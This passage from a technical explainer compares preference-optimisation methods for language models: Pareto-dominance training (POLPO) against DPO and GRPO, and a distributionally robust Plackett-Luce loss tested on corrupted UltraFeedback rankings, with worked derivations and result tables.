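| GraphDPO | 59.6% | 89.7% | 24.8% |
| DPO on all dominance pairs | 61.0% | 89.0% | 31.9% |
| POLPO | 61.3% | 90.1% | 33.8% |

When trained on the same dominance pairs, ordinary pairwise DPO scores only 0.3 points below POLPO on IFM5. On MathIF, POLPO's lead over DPO is eight of 420 questions.

### Doing without weights

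Azevedo and colleagues had to choose a weight, 1,000, for near-collisions relative to errors in metres. Pareto dominance needs no such weight. The pass rate uses weights implicitly, because it counts every check equally. If a developer accidentally includes the same test twice, that test counts double in the pass rate, but the dominance relation doesn't change.

Leaving the criteria unweighted is a disadvantage when one of them really is more important. If one traffic forecast contains a collision but gets the end points right, and another has no collision but misses by 10 metres, neither dominates the other, yet Azevedo and colleagues wanted their model to learn that comparison. In MathIF, a correct answer with one formatting mistake and a wrong answer with perfect formatting are also incomparable. When the model answered without a separate thinking phase, POLPO satisfied all the constraints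 in 81% of cases, against 56% for GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward, but it got fewer of the maths answers right (26.9% against 31.4%).

A long list of checks might also leave too few candidates comparable. If two candidates each had a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, one would dominate the other in only about one case in nine. Real checks are strongly correlated, since a good program tends to pass most of them. Groups in which results differed but no candidate dominated another made up no more than about 1% of the total.

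More often, a group provides no training signal because all its candidates have identical results. On IFM5, this was true of 52% of groups before training and 85% after it. Every response was perfect in many of these groups, but even among groups with at least one imperfect response, only 32% still gave POLPO a training signal at the end, compared with 42% for GRPO's pass-rate reward on its own responses.

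The same likelihood could handle the near-ties that led Azevedo and colleagues to leave out scenes and Haldar and colleagues to discard lists. A developer could keep this data and not rank two candidates against each other if their costs differ by less than a threshold. This always gives a valid partial order, because if A beats B and B beats C, each by more than the threshold, then A beats C by more than twice the threshold. The POLPO experiments used only pass-or-fail checks, so this use is untested.

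### Allowing for a wrong ranking

A partial order helps when the program has too little information to rank two candidates, but not when a reward model or an annotator has ranked them in the wrong order. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) changes the loss so that training does not treat any ranking as completely reliable.

One approach replaces the single observed ranking with a set of probability distributions over all K! rankings. The set contains every distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the one that puts all its probability on the observed ranking. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so a distribution is in the set if it gives the observed ranking a probability of at least 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, up to 10% of the probability can go to other rankings.

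The robust loss is the largest expected loss that any distribution in the set can produce. To make the loss as large as possible, an adversary would move the whole of ρ to the ranking with the highest Plackett-Luce loss. This splits the robust loss into two parts. With ℓ(σ) for the Plackett-Luce loss of a ranking σ, and σ* for the observed one,

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^*)+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\ell(\sigma)\Big]$$

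Finding the maximum looks expensive, but the worst ranking is always the one that sorts the candidates by ascending score, with the lowest first. Three items with weights 5, 3 and 2 show why. The probability of any ranking is a fraction whose numerator is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, whatever the order. The denominators are the total weights remaining at each stage:

| Ranking | Remaining weights | Probability | Loss |
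|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10, 5, 2 | 30/100 = 0.300 | 1.20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10, 8, 3 | 30/240 = 0.125 | 2.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10, 8, 5 | 30/400 = 0.075 | 2.59 |

The probability is lowest when the lightest item is taken first and the heaviest last, because this order keeps the remaining weights large for as long as possible. Swapping two neighbours changes only one remaining weight. For example, the step from the second row to the third swaps items 1 and 2, which changes the last weight from 3 to 5. Repeating such swaps from any starting point leads to the ascending order, and the loss never falls along the way. Sorting K scores takes very little computation, whereas a search would have to try all K! rankings.

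If the observed ranking is 1, 2, 3 and ρ is 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.59 = 1.34. The upward push on the first item drops from 0.50 to 0.34, and the downward push on the last item drops from 0.60 to 0.46.

### What the correction does to the scores

The worst-case term depends only on the policy's current scores, so it is the same whether the labelled ranking is right or wrong. It pulls the scores together because it always rewards the reverse of the policy's order.

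With two candidates, the plain loss keeps widening the preferred candidate's lead, however large it already is. The robust loss is lowest when the preferred candidate wins with probability 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 it stops widening the lead at odds of nine to one. A target margin has the opposite effect, because it pushes for a larger lead.

Suppose that 30% of the labels for such a pair are wrong. With plenty of data, the plain loss converges to a 70% probability for the better candidate, and the robust loss to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Both losses rank the pair correctly, so the benefit of the correction must come from cases where data is limited and a network trained on one label per list might otherwise memorise the wrong labels.

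Wu and colleagues prove convergence guarantees for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, apart from the normaliser. On a fixed set of lists, the robust loss is convex, so training approaches its minimum, and halving the remaining error takes about four times as many samples. If the policy generates the lists itself, the loss is no longer convex. Training is then guaranteed to come close to a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss, and the bound on the number of samples needed grows with the sixth power of K. Large neural networks do not satisfy the linearity assumption. The proofs also cover only how well training minimises the robust loss, not whether it recovers the true ranking.

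### Training on corrupted rankings

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, and corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings. Top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response into first place. The table shows Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between the policy's ordering of responses to held-out prompts and the uncorrupted rankings. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

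| Model and training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
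| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss beats the plain Plackett-Luce loss in all eight corrupted settings but does worse in both clean ones. With ρ = 0.10, it does worse than the plain loss in nine of the ten settings. The method is therefore sensitive to ρ, which a developer has to choose without knowing how bad the labels are. At ρ = 0.5, a separate run with clean labels on the smaller model scored only 0.126, and at ρ = 1 the agreement disappeared.

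Most of the gains are also small. For the smaller model with clean labels and ρ = 0.10, the paper lists 0.284 in one place and 0.261 in another, and that difference is larger than six of the eight improvements at ρ = 0.05. The other two improvements are in the settings where every training ranking has the wrong response on top, and there the correction recovers only about a fifth of the lost agreement on the smaller model and a sixth on the larger one.

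The plain Plackett-Luce loss holds up much better than pairwise DPO in these two settings, probably because the lower places in the list are still in the right order. Two existing robust versions of DPO did worse there than ordinary DPO. They give extra weight to examples with a high loss, which can be the mislabelled ones when the labels contain errors like these.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own responses, ranked by a reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The next table shows how often the trained model won:

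| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, plain | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| Four candidates, plain | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| Two candidates, best robust setting | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Four candidates, best robust setting | 10.5% | 28.9% |

Going from pairs to lists of four did not help by itself, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's errors in finer comparisons. The correction raised the win rate by about five points for lists of four and about two and a half for pairs. This fits their explanation, although lists ended up only slightly ahead of pairs. The best ρ was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger. The paper gives no error margins.

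### Errors that repeat

When a ranking is more complete than the checks can support, POLPO leaves the conflicting candidates unranked. The robust loss limits the damage from rankings that are sometimes wrong. Neither method protects against a criterion that is wrong in the same way every time.

Suppose the test for an empty list requires the answer 0, although a correct program should report an error. Of two programs that are otherwise identical in behaviour, one reports the error and fails the test, while the other returns 0 and passes. The second program dominates the first under the Pareto rule, so POLPO raises its probability in every group where the pair appears. The robust loss with ρ = 0.1 also favours the faulty program, but only up to odds of nine to one. A larger ρ brings the two closer to a tie but can never put the correct program ahead. Azevedo and colleagues' collision cost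 would have the same fault if its radius were wide enough to penalise cars driving normally in neighbouring lanes.
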